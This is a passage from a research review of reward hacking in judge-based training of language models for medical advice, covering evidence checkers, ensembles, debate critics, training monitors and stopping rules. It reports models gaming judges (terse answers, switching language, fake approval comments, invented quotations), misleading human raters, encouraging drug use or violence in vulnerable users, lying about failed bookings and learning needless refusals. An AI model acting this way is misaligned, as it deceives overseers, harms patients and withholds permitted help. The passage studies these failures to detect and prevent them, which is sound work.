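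With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the policy's average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the policy replied in one sentence that it may not, but that the person should avoid eating them. The checker found one claim in this reply and marked it as supported.

Ji and colleagues then tried to close each shortcut, and another appeared each time:

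- They penalised answers under 50 characters, and the average length recovered to 216. But 98% of the answers now involved no search at all.
- They added a bonus of 0.1 for searching. The policy searched in 96.6% of cases, but the answers shrank again, to 141 characters.
- After they limited the search budget, the policy switched to Chinese, which the checker's English instructions did not cover. Telling the policy to answer in English stopped this.

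They compared four checkers. The last column shows BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar an answer's meaning is to a physician's reference answer.

| Checker | Claims marked as supported | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 0.538 |
| Medical model with 8 billion parameters, using its word probabilities | 0% | 0.599 |
| Small classifier trained on clinical sentence pairs | 54% | 0.600 |
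| GPT-4o-mini to split the claims, the medical model to label them | 76% | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o-mini for both | 86% | 0.591 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate checker, the small classifier, trains a better model than a strong checker does. The classifier did avoid the series of shortcuts. But it beat GPT-4o-mini by only 0.009, with one training run each, and they acknowledge that a gap this small could be noise.

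The medical model in the second row marked at least 97% of claims as neutral, so it added almost nothing to the reward, yet the policy trained with it scored 0.599. By this measure, the moderate checker was no better than practically no check. Most of the improvement over the untrained model must have come from other parts of the training, such as learning to use the required answer format.

The strength of the checker doesn't fully explain the shortcuts either. Ji and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the same small classifier, which marked 85% of the claims as supported, but Qwen3-4B did not show the same decline.

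A software setting caused part of the medical model's failure by cutting the retrieved passages to 256 tokens, often only a sentence or two. Raising the limit to 768 increased the share of supported claims from 0% to 36%. The developer can find such faults before training by running the checker on a few hundred of the policy's answers and counting the labels.

Evidence checks can catch an invented drug interaction or a dose that the literature contradicts, but they can't catch omissions because they only test claims the answer makes. A developer who uses them also needs rubric criteria that require the essential advice.

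### Fixed rules

A penalty for short answers is a fixed rule, which code applies in the same way every time. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tested two such rules on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The answer key settled which choice was right, but the model also had to reason inside a marked block before answering. Some answers had only the conclusion in the block, and others put the reasoning in front of it. The reward was

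reward = correctness − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

Correctness is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and −1 for a wrong answer that also breaks the format. The answer penalty applies when the text in the block closely resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is". The structure penalty applies when too many words come before the block.

The table shows how many answers broke the format rules after training with and without the penalties. Both models have 3 billion parameters.

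| Model and test questions | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, same kind as in training | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5, other health questions | 45% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2, same kind as in training | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2, other health questions | 32% | 36% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen. For Llama, the differences could be due to chance, since each test had only 200 questions. Its accuracy on the other health questions fell from 20% to 15%. Tarek and Beheshti also counted violations using the same kind of rules that set the penalties, so a lower count shows that the model learned to avoid certain phrases and layouts, but not necessarily that it reasoned better.

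In medical advice, rules are most useful for things that code can check exactly. For example, code could reject any dose above the maximum for the patient's stated weight, however reassuring the rest of the answer was. The code would still have to find the dose and the weight in ordinary text, and a policy could avoid the rule by not giving a dose.

Rules can't fix a judge with many blind spots. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the policy soon replaced a blocked pattern with a new one, and Ji and colleagues reported a similar series of shortcuts in medicine.

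### Several judges at once

Asking several judges and combining their scores, known as an ensemble, works well against mistakes that only one of them makes. Suppose that each judge's score is

score = true quality + shared error + own error

If the judges' individual errors are independent and have the same variance, averaging k judges divides that variance by k but leaves any error they share unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for training. As the ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that is best according to the judges' average score, which includes any bias they share.

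In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 small scoring models for each task and model size. The models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary answers, but their scores diverged on answers that a policy had optimised for one of them, especially if their initial language training had started from different random settings. These differences made it useful to combine models in an ensemble. On a summarisation task, the researchers used the scores to pick the best of many summaries, then had a larger scoring model compare it with the starting policy's summary. The larger model preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time when a single model had scored the summaries, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their initial language training, and 90% with five that did not.

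The ensembles still failed when all their members gave high scores to the same feature. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Policies trained to summarise well doubled the length of their summaries. When the judges scored factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary without numbers contains fewer statements that can be wrong. For the same reason, an ensemble of medical fact-checkers might discourage a model from stating doses.

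#### How many votes a panel is worth

Newer and stronger judges also share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how well nine leading models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, comparing their verdicts with those of 100 people per item. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. The best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would achieve.

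If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the number of independent votes is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If nine judges count as only two votes, their correlation is ρ ≈ 0.44. At that correlation, even 100 judges would count as only about 2.3 votes. Using the best model from each company may not help much, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer.

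Developers can measure how much the judges' mistakes overlap by testing them on answers that physicians have labelled as harmful. If the mistakes are independent, the share of harmful answers that all the judges approve should be close to the product of their individual approval rates. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports this comparison for wrong computer programs. Three judges accepted 44.5%, 60.0% and 25.7% of the programs. If their mistakes had been independent, about 7% of the programs would have been accepted by all three, but the actual share was 16.4%.

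The overlap matters more after training. In the same study's maths experiments, a policy had learned to convince a judge that did not see the right answers. A panel of judges from three model families, all of which had to approve an answer, still accepted at least 55% of that policy's wrong answers.

#### How the votes are combined

Requiring every judge to approve an answer can backfire if the judges share a blind spot. In the earlier worked example, the judge accepts 90% of safe answers and all of the invisibly unsafe ones. Suppose three such judges have the same blind spot but wrongly reject safe answers independently.

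| Rule | Safe answers accepted | Growth per round of invisibly unsafe answers relative to safe ones | Rounds until half the answers are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 11% | 34 |
| Two of three must approve | 97% | 3% | 126 |
| All three must approve | 73% | 37% | 12 |

A majority vote slows the takeover by unsafe answers because it corrects most false rejections of safe ones. Requiring unanimity increases those rejections, which makes unsafe answers comparatively more rewarding. But if the judges have different blind spots, unanimity protects better because any one judge can reject an unsafe answer. Developers therefore need to know how much the judges' mistakes overlap before choosing a rule.

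Yue and Vance tested a panel during training. They made their judges strict so that the models would learn to say "I don't know". One judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former capitals that it could name before, none of which had appeared in training. It could still name most of them when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

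Replacing this judge with a majority vote of five hardly helped. The panel rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two trained models refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals they had known. When the researchers showed a single judge the right answers, the models trained with that judge refused none.

These wrongly rejected answers were about geography, but a panel of medical judges could teach a similar habit. If all the judges distrust advice about stopping sedatives, wrongly rejecting a few answers might teach the policy to refuse every such question. Overall accuracy might not reveal this refusal habit, as Yue and Vance found for the capitals.

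Some developers send answers to human reviewers when the judges disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a shared error moves the average score without causing disagreement. Afrasyab's clinicians found such errors among the answers that all four judges had approved. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the answers the judges agree on.

### An opposing model

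In debate training, the judge hears the case against an answer before deciding. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to act as both a solver, which writes solutions to difficult maths problems, and a critic, which argues that those solutions are wrong. The weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. They intend the critic only for training, so users would see just the solver's first answer.

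| Reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points of accuracy between the judge alone and the answer key, or about 45%. The gain is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak, whereas it fell in the runs without a critic. That stability is valuable when a developer has no answer key and can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

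Without a critic, the policy learned to write comments as if it were the judge or a critic approving the solution. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's own assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy did not learn to write such comments, although it still took some unjustified shortcuts.

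#### The critic can also exploit the judge

In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, won almost every debate and made the solver's accuracy collapse. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its visible text to between 50 and 150 words, but left its hidden reasoning unrestricted. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A drawback of the limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

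Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and complained about harmless ambiguities. Under one version of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because only attacks earned a reward. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to that of a normal judge with one round of criticism, but it didn't help the normal judge.

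Several alternatives that take less compute than debate training failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking, and a critic that did not learn along with the solver was no better than having no critic. Debate training needs more steps because half of each batch trains the critic and the learning rate has to be four times lower.

Kenton and colleagues describe less favourable results for debate from a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), also on maths. Accuracy rose, but reward hacking got worse as the critic learned to mislead the judge. That study used easier problems and restricted the policy's reasoning, which may explain the difference.

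#### What a medical test would need

These results come from maths problems and are not evidence about medicine. Each problem had one right answer, and the judge only had to decide whether the solver had found it. Medical advice can be unsafe even when every statement in it is correct, and a medical question can have several safe answers.

A critic could be particularly useful for catching omissions, which judges often miss, because an objection such as "this answer doesn't include a question about the baby's age" gives the judge a statement to check. But the critic could also win by always calling for one more warning, and the solver would then learn to write long, alarming answers, much like the policies that learned to collect rubric points.

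A convincing experiment would train the same policy on the same medical questions several times with a critic and several times without one. A third group of runs would use the critic's compute for a stronger judge instead, since that is the obvious alternative. Physicians would then compare answers from several points in training without knowing which group they came from. They would count dangerous omissions and cases of needless alarm separately, and check how often the critic's objections were false.

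For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest grading with a stronger model that is kept out of training. That would be cheaper, but a stronger model can miss the same errors as the training judge, so physicians would still have to grade the severe failures. The test would also need about 1,500 emergency questions per policy to distinguish reliably between a policy that misses 5% of emergencies and one that misses 3%.

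## Watching a training run and deciding when to stop

Better judges, rubrics and critics can slow reward hacking, but none reliably prevents it. Developers therefore need measurements that show, during training, when the answers have stopped improving. They also need to save copies of the policy along the way, called checkpoints, so they can go back to the best one.

### Why the training judge's score can't settle it

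Training raises the training judge's score, so that score tends to keep rising whether the policy is learning medicine or learning the judge's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* describes a medical run in which both happened, with Qwen3-8B as the policy and GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the policy's answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, reaching 72%.

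The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. The warning sign is that one score falls while the other rises. A large gap alone is not a sign of hacking, because one judge may be more lenient, and constant leniency would shift that judge's whole curve without changing its shape. Even opposite trends aren't proof, since the stronger judge's errors could also change as the answers change.

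A developer can't copy the stopping step from an earlier run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the step at which hacking takes over in coding tasks varied substantially between training set-ups and between repeated runs. The share of hacked answers at the start did not determine that step.

### What to log

The developer should ask the same questions at every check, so that a change in the scores reflects a change in the policy.

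| Signal | What a change can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | whether the policy is still learning what the reward encourages | also rises during hacking |
| Reference panel's score with the rubric | answers that no longer improve | misses gaps in the rubric |
| Panel's comparison with the starting model, without the rubric | harm from gaps in the rubric | depends on the instructions to the panel |
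| Answer length and number of claims | padding | both can also grow as answers improve |
| Critical failures by type | dangers that an average hides | needs many dangerous questions |
| Distance from the starting model | how much optimisation pressure the run has applied | doesn't show whether the change is good |

Regular checks with a stronger judge are affordable. In a run like the medical ones by Mahmoud and colleagues, checking 300 answers every 25 steps would mean grading about 5,700 answers, compared with about a million for the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so the checks would add roughly 11% to the cost of judging.

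Length alone is a poor reason to stop, because answers in the medical runs grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge but also to 2.8 times with the strong one. Counting claims is more informative. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through the strong-judge run. When an answer met more of the criteria for content to include, it tended to contain more claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). A developer who logged only this share would miss the increase in incorrect claims.

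In other runs, the share of claims that can be confirmed also falls. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model to write short biographies, using a reward that gave double weight to the number of facts. The average number of claims per biography, counting at most 15, rose from 4.5 to 14.4, while the share that a checker could confirm from Wikipedia fell from 23% to 11%.

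Critical failures need their own questions, taken from the rows of the harm table. Suppose the fixed sample includes 200 emergencies and the developer stops the run if the policy misses five or more. A policy that misses 0.5% of emergencies would trigger a stop in about 0.4% of checks, and one that misses 5% would trigger it in 97%. A model can read the answers first, but physicians should confirm the failures it reports and read a sample of the answers it passes.

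### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The self-internalization gap measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when it can see the rubric. At each check, the developer

1. puts each question's rubric into the policy's instructions and samples ten answers to each of 300 questions
2. calculates the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of each answer, with the rubric still in the instructions
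3. removes the rubric and calculates the same average for the same answer, given only the question
4. subtracts the first average from the second, and takes the mean over all 3,000 answers.

With ℓ for the average log-probability per token,

gap = mean of (ℓ given the question only − ℓ given the question and the rubric)

Suppose an answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is −0.3, so each token is typically about 74% as probable without the rubric (e^−0.3 = 0.74). The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

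The method works only if the answers written with the rubric are good. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, so they were a stable target. The policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. They move closer to the target if the policy learns the content the rubric requires, but not necessarily if it learns to exploit the judge.

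Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Both measures improve early in training, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, so the timing of their peaks is a harder test. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. The training judge's score peaked at the last check or the one before it.

Policies of three sizes trained with the weak medical judge gave similar results. The gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score for the one with 32 billion. Stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points below its own peak, on a scale of 100. Stopping late, at the training judge's peak, would have left it between 0.45 and 1.81 points below, a modest loss on average.

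Longer answers don't seem to explain the result. They grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

The main limitation is that the gap depends on the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when judging without the rubric. The gap also can't show which kind of failure is spreading. The evidence comes from one model family, with one run per setting, and nobody has shown that the signal works elsewhere.

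### Adding a known bias to date the onset

To test any warning sign, researchers need to know when hacking really began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL for this purpose. An ordinary judge scores each answer against the rubric, and a second judge looks for one feature, such as self-praise. The training reward is

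reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers call the ordinary score clean, although that judge may have biases of its own. Because they record the two parts separately, they can see when the policy starts to earn the bonus.

They date the onset to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature have passed their thresholds. They try 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common result.

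The policy was Qwen3-4B. Hacking occurred in six of eight combinations of dataset and bias, three of them on HealthBench:

| Training | Onset of hacking | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 42.8 |
| Clean judge | – | 47.4 |
| Bias towards certain words | step 91 | 44.4 |
| Bias towards a warm tone | step 68 | 43.2 |
| Bias towards self-praise | step 460 | 36.1 |

The first two biases kept the policy from making most of its possible gains, but only self-praise left it worse than before training. The policy also took longest to exploit self-praise. During the first 60 steps, self-praise was less common in good answers than in poor ones, and Wang and colleagues suggest that rewarding good answers therefore held it back. The other two features were about equally common in both. Each result comes from a single run, but together they show that training can go wrong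 within 100 steps after 400 healthy ones.

Hacking also spread quickly once it began. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the rewarded feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. A developer who checks every 100 steps could miss most of this rise, so checking every 20 to 50 steps is safer.

#### A detector that reads the logs

Wang and colleagues then built an agent that searches the training logs for the onset. It has access to each question, answer, rubric and total reward, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones to guess which behavior has spread, then counts that behavior at different steps to narrow down when it began to increase.

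| Run | Actual onset | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 86 |
| HealthBench, warm tone | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 |
| General instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 |
| General instructions, fixed format | 301 | 383 |
| General instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 |

The largest error was in the run with the fixed format. The habit spread gradually in that run, and the 12 threshold pairs gave onsets from step 301 to 443. The agent cost about 5 cents per run. A simpler monitor, which judged a few answers from each of 16 steps without comparing the steps, missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs. Giving it the rewards as well did not help.

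All six test runs contained hacking, so the results can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also read the logs after training had finished, when the late answers made the habit obvious. The habits left words or layouts that could be counted, but a missing emergency referral does not.

People can use the same method. A reviewer who reads only the newest high-scoring answers may accept a strange habit as normal. The change is easier to see when those answers are placed beside early-training answers to the same questions. The reviewer should then check the steps in between to find when the change began. In an exploratory test, one agent compared mainly the first and last checkpoints and dated an onset to step 631 when it was at step 116.

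### A sudden jump in the score

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a run that looked like a breakthrough. Qwen3-4B was being trained to answer general knowledge questions, with GPT-4o comparing its answers with reference answers. GPT-4o also graded the model on SimpleQA, a test that was not part of the training. It marked around 5% of the test answers as correct for about 400 steps, then about 95% within a few hundred more. None of the other 15 runs in the project behaved like this.

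Su examined a sample of 150 answers from the end of training. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of them, much less than the training curve had shown, and Su does not explain the difference. Only 6.7% of the sample contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% before training. About 85% of the answers GPT-4o accepted did not contain the reference answer.

To find the cause, Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times. The result varied by less than one percentage point on average, so the judge was making a consistent mistake. The policy had also started to use far more headings, bullet points and invented background sections, so Su had a model add similar formatting to the untrained model's answers without changing their content. The share that GPT-4o accepted rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Formatting therefore swayed the judge, but it may not fully explain the problem, because 17.3% is still well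 below 31.3%.

A medical developer should treat a jump like this as a reason to pause and read answers. Searching for a reference answer works only for short factual questions, but the other two checks work for any advice.

### Half credit for agreeing with the patient

Some habits appear only when the fixed sample contains the right kind of question. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on real patients' questions, to which they added a leading question from the patient. Half of these suggested a correct diagnosis and half an incorrect one. A judge compared the policy's answer with a physician's, and the reward was

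- 1 if the answer was consistent with the physician's
- 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with the patient's suggestion
- 0 otherwise.

The half credit simulates a judge that rewards accuracy but also agreement. The policy learned to endorse wrong diagnoses, even though a correct answer earned twice as much. It told patients more often that they were right and presented the correct diagnosis as unlikely or secondary.

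The difficulty of the questions may explain why. Before training, the model agreed with the physician on only about 25% of them. When the patient's suggestion was wrong, trying to answer correctly would therefore have earned an average reward of about 0.25, while agreeing with the patient would have earned 0.5. On an easier set, where the model was right 56% of the time, trying to answer correctly would have earned slightly more than agreeing.

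Wong and colleagues added a monitor to detect reward hacking and intervene in the reward. Their first versions helped little or not at all. The first judge used as a monitor caught only about 14% of the hacked answers in a test before training. Two improved versions used easier questions and flagged answers more readily. One also used a stronger judge. The other used a classifier that reads the policy's internal activity, and this version left flagged answers out of the update without penalising them.

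These changes cut the share of answers that endorsed a wrong diagnosis by 22 to 23 percentage points compared with no monitoring, to the level seen in training without the half credit. Accuracy fell by about one point at most. The result is firmer than most in this field because Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times. However, they had built in the flaw themselves, and a developer usually doesn't know in advance which flaw to look for. The improved classifier also flagged nearly half of the acceptable answers in a test, which would waste much of the training data.

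A policy can also learn to evade a monitor that penalises it, so fewer alarms don't prove that the behaviour has stopped. The developer should measure the behaviour separately, for example by asking each question in the fixed sample once with a correct suggestion and once with an incorrect one. If the policy's diagnosis changes with the suggestion, the policy is learning to agree.

### KL penalties in practice

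A KL penalty doesn't remove the need to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge went wrong with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, and Wong and colleagues' medical runs went wrong with 0.001. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like stopping early. In the ProRubric study, only a penalty strong enough to prevent most of the learning protected a policy trained on the weighted sum.

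Distance from the starting model is still useful for comparing runs, because 100 steps at a high learning rate can change a policy more than 300 at a low one. But a short distance doesn't guarantee safety. In the earlier example, where the share of missed emergencies rises from 0.5% to 5%, the change could add as little as 0.0007 to the average KL divergence, too little to notice on a chart.

### A stopping rule

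*EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping after a set number of consecutive declines in an outside evaluation and keeping the best checkpoint. On simulated training curves, the rule wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. But real scores often fluctuate around a plateau. In the science run with the weak judge, the panel's score hardly improved after step 200, but at checks 50 steps apart it never fell twice in a row. A rule that waits for two consecutive declines would have let this run continue to the end.

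Waiting for a lack of improvement avoids this problem. A medical developer could save a checkpoint every 50 steps, test it on the fixed sample and apply these rules:

1. Stop at once if any critical failure exceeds its limit, such as five missed emergencies out of 200.
2. Pause and read answers if the training judge's score jumps, or if it rises while the panel's score falls.
3. Stop when three checks in a row have failed to beat the panel's best score by at least half a point out of 100.
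4. Keep the checkpoint that set this best score, provided it passes the limits on critical failures. If it doesn't, go back to the best one that does.
5. If the panel prefers the starting model's answers when it judges without the rubric, don't use the checkpoint. Correct the rubric before training again.

The table applies the third rule to scores that Mahmoud and colleagues published for steps 0 to 450. Two rows use HealthBench instead of the panel.

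| Run and measure | Rule stops at | Checkpoint kept | Its score | Score at step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge, panel | step 400 | step 250 | 37.9 | 36.0 |
| Medicine, weak judge, HealthBench | step 350 | step 200 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| Medicine, strong judge, HealthBench | step 450 | step 300 | 31.7 | 31.6 |
| Science, weak judge, panel | step 350 | step 200 | 35.3 | 35.3 |

The rule ends the weak judge's runs early and lets the strong judge's run continue to the last check. A developer should set the margin before training, because it is easy to find thresholds that suit curves one has already seen. One way to do this is to sample and grade the starting model's answers several times and choose a margin larger than the usual difference between the scores.

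## When patients or doctors are the judges

The panel in this stopping rule consists of language models, which can miss the same errors as the training judge. People could judge instead, but they also approve bad answers, and training makes whatever they approve more common. How much they help depends on who they are and what they can check.

| Human verdict | Mistakes the person can often see | Mistakes the person often misses |
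|---|---|---|
| Patient's approval, such as a thumbs-up | confusing wording, a misread question, advice that doesn't fit the patient's life | wrong doses, missing warnings, harm that appears later |
| Paid rater's preference between answers | contradictions, ignored instructions, claims that a supplied source refutes | most medical errors, anything the supplied material leaves out |
| Clinician's assessment | wrong doses, missed referrals, dangerous drug interactions | facts the patient never mentioned, errors outside the clinician's specialty |

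Clinicians notice the most dangerous mistakes, but they can't grade every answer in a training run. At five minutes each, a million answers would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work for one doctor. Developers therefore usually train a scoring model on a smaller number of human verdicts, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy can then exploit people's mistakes as well as the scoring model's.

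### Raters who approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's errors harder for people to spot. In one task, a small model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. One judge used in training was itself trained on human verdicts on such arguments, and another on the public's general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, the model wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed the two easiest tests, to imitate people who check code with a few simple tests of their own.

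People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 paid evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten experienced students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training judge | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
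|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The model's accuracy barely changed. The students evaluating its programs had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the later ones (558 seconds compared with 540). The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, but they passed the tests the students thought of.

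A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, suggests that flaws in the set-up inflated these effects. They found that the training judge for the story task never saw the story. The policy saw only a short opening excerpt, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore still reward persuasive answers but could hardly reward correct ones.

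When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result. They reran only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the tests with people.

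In the 2024 experiment, evaluators approved more wrong answers after training, but this is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect, because the experiment relied on a judge that hadn't read the story. That flaw is still relevant to medicine. A rater who sees only a patient's message and the reply, without test results or a medication list, is in much the same position.

### How lay people rate inaccurate advice

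Patients usually have even less to check an answer against. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from an online health forum where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 also answer them. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. The researchers then showed lay people 30 accurate GPT-3 answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 doctors' replies. In the experiment below, 96 participants rated these responses without knowing the source.

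| | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice, from 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The news site DHInsights reported the study under the headline *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), "even when it's wrong". This slightly overstates the result, because the difference between the inaccurate answers and the doctors' replies could be due to chance. The doctors' replies were also hasty forum posts, some with typing errors.

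The comparison between accurate and inaccurate answers matters more for training. If these participants were the judge, they would accept 87% of inaccurate answers and reject 5% of accurate ones. In the earlier formula for random errors, the useful signal would shrink to

J = 1 − 0.87 − 0.05 = 0.08

of its full strength. Even this is optimistic, because the errors are probably not random. Participants found both groups of AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' replies, and a policy can learn to write clearly without learning any medicine.

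The study is a limited guide to current patients. GPT-3 is an old model, the participants only imagined being the patient, and the "inaccurate" group included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe" rather than "no". Someone who had the illness might read more critically or be more eager for reassurance.

Physicians were also biased. Three who knew the source of each answer rated the AI answers less accurate than the doctors' replies, while six who did not know found no significant difference. Comparisons between a policy's answers and doctors' should therefore hide from the judges who wrote each answer.

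### Training on users' approval

A policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn to exploit mistakes that many raters make. But when a patient is the judge, the patient's messages reveal something about them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what a policy can do with that information.

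Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made answers with a thumbs-up more probable and those with a thumbs-down less probable. In the therapy-style setting, users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drug use, and some of them approved when the chatbot encouraged it. The starting model almost never encouraged these urges. Within a few rounds of training on users who all rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use.

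Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users exploitable. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage them and gave the rest appropriate advice. The result also held when nothing explicitly stated that the users were gullible.

An example with invented approval rates shows why feedback from 98% of users can't override feedback from the vulnerable 2%. Suppose that 80% of the larger group approve of honest advice and 10% approve of encouragement, while in the vulnerable group 30% approve of honest advice and 80% approve of encouragement.

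| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.4% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 80.0% |

A model that can't tell the groups apart gets the highest average approval by being honest. Once it can, harming the vulnerable users raises average approval by one percentage point, so a developer who compares the two versions on real users would see a small improvement.

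The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. Adding safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it made the model look safer on standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the therapy setting the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In another setting, where a travel assistant's booking tool had failed, the assistant stopped lying that the booking had succeeded and started talking users out of the trip instead.

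Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the damage. When 2% of users were exploitable, the therapy model scored no differently from the untrained model. To detect the damage, a developer would have had to read the model's answers to vulnerable users in particular.

#### Evidence from real users

These users were simulated, and real patients may give fainter clues about how they will react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from real users of Meta's chatbot. The researchers trained a model to predict which answers would receive a heart emoji, then used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. When they gave the heart reward its largest weight, users gave 28% more hearts.

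The scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the tone became more effusive. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The predictions were good, correlating at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The problem was therefore what the hearts measured, and a more accurate judge would not have solved it.

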